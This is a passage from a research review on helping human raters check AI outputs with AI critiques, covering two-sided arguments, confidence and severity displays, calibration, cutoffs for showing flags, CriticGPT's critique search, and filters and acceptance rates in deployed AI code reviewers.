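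Showing raters arguments for both sides neither helped nor misled them in Jain's experiment. These arguments contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the model had not been trained to argue for both sides. Length was also a problem for Wang and colleagues. Showing arguments for both labels barely changed average hatefulness ratings, but 69 of the 300 people shown the longest pair never scrolled down to read all of it.

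Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, are more positive about two-sided arguments. They gave high school graduates an AI's answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the problems, so they had to judge the answers largely by what the AI provided.

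| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Answer and summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. The summary of the model's reasoning also led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, and the full reasoning produced the same overall accuracy as the two-sided arguments, 60.4%. With 25 people per condition, each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven judgments.

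The one-sided argument did fit the pattern from other studies, since people accepted more answers of both kinds. They also found it helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other explanation, so here too people's approval was a poor guide to whether an explanation helped them judge.

Two-sided arguments may be more useful to people who have no other way to check an answer. Jain's raters could search the web, while these participants were not supposed to use outside tools.

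The AI can also lay out evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one, an approach called evaluative AI. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this on people reporting illegal online content, who had to identify the relevant legal provision. They were more accurate with evaluative AI than with a conventional AI explanation, and lost less accuracy when the AI was wrong. How much less they lost depended on the kind of error the AI made.

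### When doubts don't change the result

Raters can become more skeptical of an AI and still leave its work unchanged. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration, with a chatbot to answer questions about the papers. The ordinary version of the chatbot linked its answers to passages in the papers. The PaperTrail version split each answer into claims, matched them with evidence, and showed which claims lacked support and what the answer had left out.

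| Measure | Links to passages | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI's draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Rating of the interface's usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail, but they didn't change its drafts any more than they did without it. More than half mentioned a lack of time, since they were supposed to finish each task in about 20 minutes. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." The system was also slow, and some participants found the screen cluttered.

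This doesn't prove that people knowingly left errors in the text. The researchers measured how many words changed, so correcting one wrong number would barely change the result. PaperTrail also analyzed the chatbot's answers, not the draft, so participants had to work out what an unsupported claim in an answer meant for the text they were editing. A critique attached to the draft would have saved them that step.

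The teachers in the study by Dong and colleagues also seldom revised their scores, whether or not the AI's score was correct. They recognized 29% of the planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they had started from their own scores, while PaperTrail's users started from the AI's work, so the teachers kept the AI's errors out by leaving their scores unchanged.

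### When is a reason cheap to check?

A reason is most useful when checking it takes much less work than finding the flaw. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people labeling text with AI, found that those who saw the AI's explanations agreed more with its labels. It notes that people tend to skip checking when the effort outweighs the expected benefit, and that written explanations take a lot of effort to check. The table gives some invented examples.

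| Reason for a flag | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|
| "The notice reads: 'Open Tuesday to Sunday.'" | Find one line in the notice |
| "This function crashes if the list is empty." | Run it once with an empty list |
| "The report never mentions side effects." | Search or read the whole report |
| "The proof assumes what it is trying to prove." | Understand the proof |

With the first two reasons, a rater can decide whether the critique is right without trusting the critic. The other two may be just as correct, but a rater who is short of time or expertise will probably have to trust the critic on them. A suggested fix can also serve as a reason, and how easy it is to check depends on the task.

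Even a genuine quotation can mislead if the critic leaves out the next sentence. Letting the rater open the source at the right place helps, but the source may not contain everything they need. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed for almost a fifth of the claims, and people judged those claims less accurately.

When people correctly overruled ChatGPT's explanation in that experiment, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false but then confirmed that the man in question had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, as the claim stated. Raters shouldn't count on finding such contradictions, because a better model will probably produce fewer of them, even when its conclusion is wrong.

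When a source can settle whether a flaw exists, a tool could leave out the critic's conclusion. It could show "every day" from the summary next to "Open Tuesday to Sunday" from the notice and ask whether the two agree. The critic's argument could appear after the rater answers or on request. This approach would be the closest equivalent to the quotations in Jain's experiment, but no published study appears to have tested it with critiques. It also wouldn't work for flaws such as a bad design decision in code, where there is often nothing to show except the critic's argument.

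## Do confidence and severity scores help?

Showing people an AI's confidence changes how much they trust it in a particular case, but several experiments found that this did not make their decisions more accurate. Shading that gets stronger as the AI's confidence rises helped people search images, and may help with text if the confidence score tracks errors. The effect of severity labels is less clear, because the available translation experiments don't separate it from the effect of the flags.

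### Why the two scores should stay separate

Suppose a critic warns that a piece of code may delete the wrong customer's data, and also flags a spelling mistake in an error message. Multiplying the harm each problem would cause by the critic's confidence in that flag gives the expected harm, which indicates how much each flag deserves a check.

| Flag (invented) | Harm if real | Confidence | Expected harm |
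|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the wrong data | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Spelling mistake | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

Sorting by confidence alone would put the spelling mistake first. Sorting by severity alone would put the data flag first even if its confidence were only 5%, when its expected harm would be 0.5, less than the spelling mistake's 0.9. The calculation also needs a trustworthy confidence score. If flags marked 30% were right less than 9% of the time, the spelling mistake should come first.

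Sarti and colleagues conflated confidence with severity in their human highlights. They labeled an error "major" if all three earlier translators had edited the words and "minor" if only two had, reasoning that more people notice serious errors. But agreement is closer to confidence than to severity, since all three translators might fix an obvious typo while only two notice a wrong number.

### Where confidence scores come from

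Confidence scores mean different things depending on how the designer obtains them.

| Source of the score | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether a critique is good | Which of two answers the model leans toward | The model may repeat the mistake it made in the critique |
| Agreement among repeated runs | How consistently the model reaches the same verdict | A mistake the model makes every time looks certain |
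| Score from a reward model trained on human preferences | How much raters would probably like the critique | A persuasive false critique can score well |
| Confidence the model states when asked | The number or phrase the model writes | Models often state too much confidence |
| Probability of each word in the output | How predictable the wording was | Unusual but correct wording looks doubtful |

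*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for finding uncertain spans, notes that scores based on agreement between a model's samples show the least uncertainty when every sample repeats the same false claim.

The way a designer asks a model for its confidence also affects how certain it claims to be. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also suggests that a high number may mean the model has committed to an answer, not that the answer is right.

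To check calibration, researchers need flags they know are right or wrong. They group the flags by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its flags that are right.

| Average confidence (invented example) | Number of flags | Share that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 50 | 60% | 0 points |
| 30% | 50 | 40% | 10 points |

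A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

error = Σ (flags in group / all flags) × |average confidence − share right|

Here it is 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 10, or 12.5 percentage points.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated without being useful. If 40 of a critic's 60 flags are right and it gives them all 67% confidence, the scores are almost perfectly calibrated, but the rater can't tell from them which 20 to doubt. Calibration can also change with the material, so designers should check it on the kind of outputs their raters will see.

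### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

The clearest demonstration comes from a study without language models. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then decided whether to use the AI's instead. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, phrased as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated, and they paid participants for correct answers.

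People who saw the AI's confidence scores relied on it more when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every confidence level. The scores therefore moved trust in the right direction, but they did not improve accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both the people and the AI. The AI was right 75% of the time and the people 65%. The people were less accurate than the AI even where it was unsure, so falling back on their own judgment in those cases didn't help. Where the AI was very confident, people usually agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers.

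Palod and colleagues explain the result by noting that people can't tell right answers from wrong ones when both have the same confidence score. Suppose a critic marks 100 flags as 70% likely to be right, and 70 of them are. The score is the same for all 100, so it can't help the rater find the 30 false ones. A rater who has only the score should accept all 100 flags, which gives 70 correct decisions. Accepting a random 70 to match the score would give only 58 on average: 49 real flags accepted and 9 false ones rejected.

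A score can still help if it shows raters when to trust their own judgment over the critic's. In the next example, also invented, the critic raises the same number of flags at each of two confidence levels.

| Critic's confidence | Critic right | Rater A right alone | Rater B right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 75% |

Rater A does best by following the critic on both the 90% and the 60% flags, which gives 75% accuracy with or without the scores. Rater B does best by following the critic only on the 90% flags, which gives 82.5% accuracy, compared with 75% for Rater B or the critic alone. Confidence scores should therefore be most useful to raters who know things the critic doesn't.

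Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by showing them a fact it lacked, the person's marital status. This did not significantly change how much participants trusted the AI. But the AI was almost as accurate without this fact, so participants may have gained little from having it.

Raters need information about the individual case to catch false flags among critiques with the same confidence level. Most participants in the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* found the underlying evidence the most useful information, whether the AI's certainty was high or low. Every participant also saw a numerical certainty score, so the experiment can't show whether the score itself helped.

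### Confidence in a language model's answers

Newer experiments with language models have not been more encouraging. Jain and colleagues found that people over-relied on an AI's verdict when it came with a confidence score. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested scores at different levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no scores, and the others saw one of three displays:

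- **One score:** a bar showing how uncertain the model was about the whole answer.
- **A score for each step:** a diagram of the arguments for and against the main claim, each with its own score.
- **Shaded words:** a darker red background for words the model had been less sure of.

| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
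| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, but people agreed more with both its right and wrong answers. Perhaps an answer with only a few dark words looked safe overall.

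Scoring each step had a different drawback. People searched the web less often, on 25% of questions compared with 34% without scores, and opened fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without outside sources. That would be a problem for raters, because the scores came from the same model as the answer.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because all three displays also looked different, and the shading used word probabilities while the other two used the model's stated confidence. The researchers also note that these scores are often overconfident, so better scores might have helped more.

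### Shades of color

Shading by confidence can show people uncertain places that a cutoff would hide. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) compared the two approaches by having people look for McDonald's restaurants in satellite photos. A neural network helped by estimating how likely each part of a photo was to contain one. "Hard" highlighting drew red boxes around places where the probability was above 50%. "Soft" highlighting tinted the photo red, more strongly where the probability was higher.

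In one experiment, 90 people heard a buzzer whenever they clicked on the wrong place and could then try again. In another, 90 people learned whether they were right only after submitting their answer.

| Measure | No highlights | Boxes | Graded tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with a buzzer for wrong clicks | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Restaurants found, without a buzzer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
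| Ability to tell restaurants from other places (d′), without a buzzer | 2.07 | 2.45 | 2.60 |

In the buzzer experiment, the tint also helped people find restaurants that the network had rated below 50%. However, people spent longer on photos with no restaurant, 11.3 seconds with the tint compared with 9.6 seconds with boxes.

Without the buzzer, both the tint and the boxes made people choose more wrong places. The measure d′ accounts for these false alarms, and a higher value means people were better at telling right places from wrong ones. By this measure, both kinds of highlighting were clearly better than none, but the tint's advantage over boxes narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

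These results may not apply to text. Someone may recognize the restaurant as soon as they look at a tinted rooftop, but a rater who reads a shaded sentence may still have to check a source. This could be why shading helped with the photos but not with the medical answers.

What the shading measures also matters. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers fix faulty code written by Codex, an early OpenAI code model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on words the model had given a low probability, and one with highlights on words that programmers were likely to change. These last highlights marked words that at least four of six earlier participants had changed when fixing the same code. Both methods marked about the same amount of code.

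| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability words | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted words that programmers changed | None highlighted | 26% | 65% |
| The same words changed by programmers without highlights | Not applicable | 23% | 47% |

Programmers were significantly faster when the highlights marked likely edits than when they marked low-probability words, but the differences in tests passed were not significant. Highlighting low-probability words hardly changed what people edited. Those words were often correct. For example, a model gives any one variable name a low probability because many names would work.

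The predictions of likely edits were a best case, since they relied on people who had already worked on the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues also warn that a model trained on edits would miss errors that programmers overlook. A critic trained on the flags raters accept could likewise miss errors that raters overlook.

A model's internal uncertainty can still be useful, however. Sarti and colleagues created their uncertainty highlights by running the translation model ten times with random parts of it switched off and measuring how much its word probabilities varied. In preliminary tests, this variation matched human edits better than the trained error detectors did, so designers should test a score on their own task before displaying it as colors.

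### Numbers or words?

People disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about possible displays. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had verified the answer, so there was no need to check it.

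Most of the interviewees still preferred percentages to labels such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact. But when the programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues saw sketches of other designs, almost all of them rejected exact probabilities, which they found hard to interpret while working. Several liked different shades because these would help them decide where to look first.

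People also differ widely in what they mean by "very confident", as Warren and colleagues note. Small changes in wording can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Warren and colleagues then tested displays of sources and of confidence, shown as labels, percentages or more prominent bubbles, in an experiment with 5,151 people. Both kinds of display had small effects on people's impressions of a chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right. The experiment doesn't show which format is best for raters, because it measured impressions such as trust and perceived accuracy, not whether people could find errors.

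*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a set of design guidelines, recommends presenting confidence as categories or suggested actions unless people expect statistics. A rating tool might show "Check this against the source" instead of "55%". If the tool shows numbers, "About 7 in 10 flags like this one are right" is harder to misunderstand than "70% confident". This phrase is similar to the wording Zhang and colleagues used, and it is justified only if someone has checked the calibration.

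### Do severity labels steer raters or anchor them?

A severity label could direct raters to serious flaws first. This would help because, in Saunders and colleagues' experiment with summaries, AI critiques increased reports of minor flaws the most. But a label could also anchor raters. A rater who sees "minor" may not consider how the flaw would affect a user.

The study by Sarti and colleagues can't show which effect is stronger, because every highlight had a severity level and the only comparison group had no highlights. Translators corrected more of the planted critical errors with highlights, but the severity levels may not have helped. The highlights from the trained detector also gave "critical" and "major" errors the same severity level, so the worst errors didn't stand out.

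Changes to pre-filled labels are also hard to interpret. In the study by Riley and colleagues, translators changed about a quarter of the AI's marks, sometimes changing the severity. When they left a severity alone, they may have agreed with it or been anchored by it. These translation studies provide no direct evidence about code review or security alerts, where a falsely reassuring label could leave a dangerous bug in place.

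Researchers could separate the two effects by giving groups of raters the same critiques with no labels, accurate labels, or some labels deliberately set too high or too low. If labels direct attention, raters with accurate labels should miss fewer serious flaws than raters with none. If labels anchor judgment, raters' own severity ratings should move toward the altered labels.

Raters also need less help judging a flaw's severity than finding it. Once they understand what is wrong, they can often judge the harm themselves, and they may know more than the critic about how people will use the output. A wrong opening day is serious for someone planning to visit a museum but hardly matters to someone writing about its architecture. Until there is better evidence, a cautious design would use the critic's severity scores to decide what raters check first, and ask raters for their own severity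 rating before showing them the critic's.

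## How likely to be right should a flag be before it is shown?

The right cutoff depends on the flaw and on the rater. A flag is worth showing if the expected benefit of catching a real flaw outweighs the time spent checking and the risk that the rater accepts a false flag. So a flag that is probably wrong can still be worth showing if the flaw would be serious and the flag is easy to check. Companies that run AI code reviewers usually use a higher cutoff, because developers stop reading comments from a tool that is often wrong. Researchers don't know which cutoff leads to the best ratings of AI outputs.

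### Why catching more flaws means more false flags

A critic in effect scores every suspicious place, and the tool shows those that score above a cutoff. Real flaws score higher on average than false flags, but the scores overlap because an unusual, correct sentence can look more suspicious than a subtle error. With a lower cutoff, raters therefore see more real flaws and more false flags.

False flags quickly outnumber real flaws when flaws are rare. Suppose an answer has 1,000 spans, of which 20 are flawed, and the critic catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound spans. It then raises 16 true flags and 49 false ones (5% of 980), for a precision of about 25%. In general,

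precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the share of spans that are flawed, s the share of flaws caught, and f the share of sound spans flagged. If a better model leaves only 5 flaws in 1,000 spans, the same critic raises 4 true flags and about 50 false ones, and its precision falls to 7%. Critics therefore have to improve along with the models they check just to keep the same precision.

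The next table, also invented, shows this critic at three cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Real flaws flagged (of 20) | False flags | Precision | Precision of the flags added by lowering the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 10 | 50% | |
| Medium | 16 | 49 | 25% | 13% |
| Loose | 19 | 147 | 11% | 3% |

The last column matters most when choosing a cutoff. At the medium setting, a quarter of all flags are right, but of the 45 flags that the strict setting would have hidden, only 6 are right.

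*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured this tradeoff on 174 code changes, each with a known bug. It compared models that reviewed the code once with models that reviewed it and then looked again for bugs they had missed. Another AI model sorted the comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise, meaning comments that were wrong, irrelevant or insignificant. The noise counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

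| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Noise comments | Useful comments per noise comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 47 | About 220 | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, second look | 57 | About 380 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 32 | About 230 | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, second look | 48 | About 790 | 0.91 |

The second look found 10 more bugs with the larger model but added about 160 noise comments. With the smaller model, it found 16 more bugs but added about 550 noise comments. Pereira and colleagues suggest that a small model asked to find more problems has trouble concluding that there are none.

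A better critic can catch more real bugs while raising fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5.1-Codex, given access to the whole code base, did both compared with GPT-5. The designers of any one critic still have to choose a cutoff, because a lower one catches more bugs but raises more false alarms.

### A rule for showing a flag

Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected saving from a correct finding against the cost of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. For raters, it helps to split these terms further, because a correct flag achieves nothing if the rater rejects it. Let

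- p be the chance that the flag is real,
- r and a be the chances that the rater accepts a real flag and a false one,
- V be the value of catching the flaw,
- H be the harm of accepting a false flag, and
- c be the cost of checking the flag.

V, H and c have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of work. The expected value of showing the flag is

p·r·V − (1 − p)·a·H − c

and this is zero or more if

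p ≥ (c + aH) / (rV + aH).

The values below are only illustrations. The first row uses V = 10, H = 5, c = 1, r = 0.9 and a = 0.2, and each other row changes one of these.

| Situation | Show the flag if its chance of being real is at least |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 20% |
| The rater accepts half of all false flags (a = 0.5) | 30% |
| A quotation makes the flag quick to check (c = 0.3) | 13% |
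| The flaw is ten times as serious (V = 100) | 2% |
| The flaw is trivial (V = 1) | Never |

A single cutoff for all flags is a poor choice if the flaws differ much in severity. A nitpick may not be worth showing even if it is certainly correct.

By the same rule, the strict setting is the best of the three earlier cutoffs. With the starting values, it is worth 60 units, compared with 30 for the medium setting and −142 for the loose one. The medium setting is worth less than the strict one, even though its overall precision of 25% is above the required 20%, because the flags it adds are right only 13% of the time.

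Designers can estimate *r* and *a* by mixing known real flags and planted false ones into ordinary work. In a study by Riley and colleagues, translators left 18% to 29% of the planted false flags in a pre-filled form, which gives a first estimate of *a* for that kind of display. If *a* were 29%, the cutoff in the first row would rise from 20% to 23%.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts the full benefit of a flag even when the rater might have found the flaw anyway. If raters would find half of such flaws unaided, the flag raises the chance of catching one from 0.5 to 0.9, so r should be replaced by the difference, 0.4. This doubles the cutoff from 20% to 40%. Flags are most useful for flaws that people tend to miss, and a critic that mainly repeats what raters would notice anyway has to be more precise for its flags to be worth showing.

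The rule also judges each flag separately, although every false flag can affect how people treat the next one. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a code reviewer used at ByteDance, reports that developers who faced many comments tended to ignore all of them, and that early mistakes badly damaged trust. If a run of false flags lowers r from 0.9 to 0.5, the cutoff in the first row rises to 33%, so some flags worth showing to a trusting rater are no longer worth showing. A false flag therefore does more harm than the formula implies, and the real cutoff should be somewhat higher.

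Finally, the designer needs a reliable estimate of p, and raw confidence scores often don't provide one. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tests scores by hiding all code revisions that score below a cutoff and measuring the precision of the rest. In some of its tests, the higher cutoffs hid every revision because none scored above them.

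### How CriticGPT chose the length of its critiques

The researchers behind CriticGPT controlled the tradeoff without estimating a probability for each flag. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, generates many critiques of the same answer and then picks one. It relies on a reward model trained to predict how raters would rank critiques. McAleese and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The program adds the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to quote part of the answer and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
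2. The reward model scores all four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end of each kept critique, along with any last paragraph that contains no quotation. It then adds another opening marker, which forces the critic to make a further comment. The critic writes four continuations of each critique, or eight in total.
4. The program again keeps the best two and repeats the process, for four rounds altogether. This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
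5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

A highlight is a quoted passage with its comment. The length modifier sets how much reward the program will give up for one more highlight. An invented example with three critiques shows its effect:

| Critique | Reward score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.3 | Total with modifier 1 |
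|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 highlights | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 4 highlights | 1.6 | 1.6 | **2.8** | 5.6 |
| 5 highlights | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 | **5.7** |

With no modifier, the short, safe critique ranks first. A high modifier selects the longest one, even though the reward model gives it the lowest score. Designers can therefore change the balance for each project without retraining the critic.

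McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, which gave critiques with two, three, four and five highlights on average. Longer critiques missed fewer serious problems but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. The standard version of CriticGPT used the modifier that gave four highlights. Without the search, the trained critic was more cautious and very precise, but it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The same search made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more thorough, but they never reached high precision. The search still needs a good critic, because it can only choose among the comments that the critic produces.

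The method also scores whole critiques, so a false comment can get through in the company of three good ones.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on the curve was best for the people who provide training data. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings at each setting, train a model on each set, and compare the results, which they considered too expensive.

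### The case for recall and the case for precision

A designer who favors recall expects raters to remove false flags more easily than they find flaws the AI missed. The translation researchers who pre-filled error marks expected the same. In the rule, c is small when the rater only has to glance at a few words and click.

Human code reviewers miss many bugs, which is another argument for recall. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change went in and missed the other half. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, mentioned 64.2% of the missed bugs in its top five comments. Together, human and AI reviewers would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs if developers had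 accepted every correct comment.

The AI reviewer was instructed by default to report only important findings. Yang and colleagues found that instructing it to explore more improved detection by up to 5.8%, using about 10% more computation. But their test only checks whether a known bug appears among the comments, not how many false flags a developer would have to read to find it.

Developers also notice when an AI reviewer leaves out too much or explains too little. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most common problem was incomplete AI comments, which 54% of respondents encountered at least half the time.

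One reason to show only flags that are likely to be right is that checking them takes time. To judge a comment about code, a developer may have to read several files or run a test. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that after a company introduced an AI reviewer, the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Developers accepted most of the comments, so even useful flags may take up a lot of time. However, the effect varied widely between projects, and in one the time roughly halved. Other changes at the company could also have affected these times.

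Reviewers who see more comments also don't necessarily find more of the serious bugs. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor issues that expert developers found but not the number of severe ones, and didn't save the developers time.

Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall in their AI code reviewer to reduce false alarms, because they expected people to bypass a noisy tool. The reviewer leaves comments on only 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. For automatic checks during training, they recommend favoring recall instead, because no person has to read the false alarms and a missed error can reinforce bad behavior in the model.

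Raters who grade outputs for RLHF fall between these two cases. Like developers, they have to read each flag and can lose patience with a bad critic. But they are paid to check, and a flaw they miss may shape the next model. This is a reason to show them less certain flags than a developer would tolerate, at least for serious flaws. Showing too many could still do harm, because a false flag that a rater accepts also ends up in the training data.

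### Filters in deployed code reviewers

Published systems rarely apply a cutoff to a calibrated probability. Most use a second model, or the same model again, to check whether a comment is good enough. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an explicit cutoff in an automated code reviewer built for a large video company. The model rates each of its comments from 1 to 7 on whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is fake, and how serious the problem is. Low scores on the first two scales are bad, and the system drops any comment that scores 4 or less on either. The researchers chose 4 by judgment and checked it with developers in a pilot.

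Two more filters follow. One merges the comments of three AI reviewers and drops those that only one of them made. The other rates the remaining comments again, using the original code. The team tested the system with Llama 3.1 405B on past changes that had caused real losses. The first two rows are averages for a single AI reviewer.

| Stage | Changes whose key bug was caught | Comments that were false alarms |
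|---|---|---|
| All comments | 37% | 94% |
| After the score cutoff | 33% | 92% |
| After merging three reviewers | 31% | 88% |
| After the second rating | 20% | 75% |

The filters raised precision from about 6% to 25% but lost almost half of the important bugs. The percentages are consistent with 45 changes, so the last step alone removed five of the 14 remaining bugs. Its effect depended heavily on the model. With the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, the second rating cut the share of bugs caught from 20% to 2%. With Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model, it lost no bugs but also removed fewer false alarms. Designers should therefore check which flags a filter removes before relying on it.

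Sun and colleagues give enough detail to do that for ByteDance's reviewer. One model raises comments based on 219 rules, and a second model answers yes or no on whether to keep each one. In a test on 1,397 pieces of code, the filter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. These percentages imply that it removed 147 comments, of which 44 (30%) were correct. The rule's starting values require a 20% chance of being correct, so many of those comments would have been worth showing. If developers accepted half of all false comments, the filter would have been about right.

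The cutoff can also depend on whether the filter is trained to give reasons for its verdicts. Sun and colleagues trained one version to give only a verdict and another to give a verdict followed by its reasons. On 400 comments, the second version kept 49 fewer false comments but also 17 fewer correct ones. They chose it because they valued precision over recall.

ByteDance also drops whole rules that fall short of two standards. Over two weeks, a rule is expected to reach a precision of about 65%, and developers are expected to change the lines it flags about 25% of the time. The second standard helps identify comments that are correct but unwelcome, such as a complaint about an unexplained number 100 in code. In a survey of 137 users, slightly more people complained about unnecessary comments than about incorrect ones.

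*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a similar system at the software company Atlassian. One filter checks whether a comment is factually correct and another checks whether a developer could act on it, according to ZenML's summary of the work, *AI-Driven Code Review Agent Reduces PR Cycle Time by 30.8%* (2026).

### What acceptance rates can tell a designer

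Companies often judge their cutoff by the share of comments developers accept. Two more papers help show how widely these rates vary: *iCodeReviewer* (2025), about a tool for finding security problems, and *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), about AI reviewers on GitHub.

| Source | What counted as success | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| *iCodeReviewer* | Comment accepted, in one production line | 84% for C/C++, 71% for Java |
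| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Comment accepted and implemented | 73.8% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Author changed the code in response | 52.7% |
| ZenML, on Atlassian | Comment led to a code change | 38.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Flagged lines changed, for any reason (Go language) | 26.7% |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | Valid comment led to a code change | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool |

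Developers at ByteDance changed 35–46% of the code that human reviewers had flagged, and in the GitHub study 60% of valid human comments led to changes. Even good comments often lead to no change, so a low rate of changes doesn't prove that most flags were false.

A high rate doesn't prove that they were right, either. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and fixing a problem are different things. A developer may also change the flagged lines for an unrelated reason.

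*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) evaluates many tools the same way, using an AI model to compare each tool's suggestions with what developers did next. Precision is the share of suggestions that developers acted on, and recall is the share of the issues they fixed that the tool had raised. The figures marked "about" follow from the combined scores in the paper.

| AI code reviewer | Precision | Recall |
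|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 75.5% | 46.6% |
| Greptile | 72.6% | About 37% |
| Qodo | About 60% | 47.2% |
| CodeRabbit | About 55% | 49.9% |

CodeRabbit had the highest recall of the 15 tools ranked, but its recall was only three points higher than Cubic's, and its precision was about 20 points lower. The tools worked on different projects, so the table doesn't show what would happen if one tool changed its cutoff. The company that maintains the benchmark also funded it, and two of its authors work for companies whose tools it ranks.

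More than half of the code changes showed no human activity after the AI's review, and the researchers excluded these because nobody may have read the comments. Experts who couldn't see how developers had responded judged that 60.7% of a set of 150 comments identified real issues. Tools with more accurate comments tended to have higher acceptance rates (a correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools). Acceptance rates can therefore help compare critics, but to estimate p for the display rule, designers need experts to check a sample of the flags, including some that the filter would hide.

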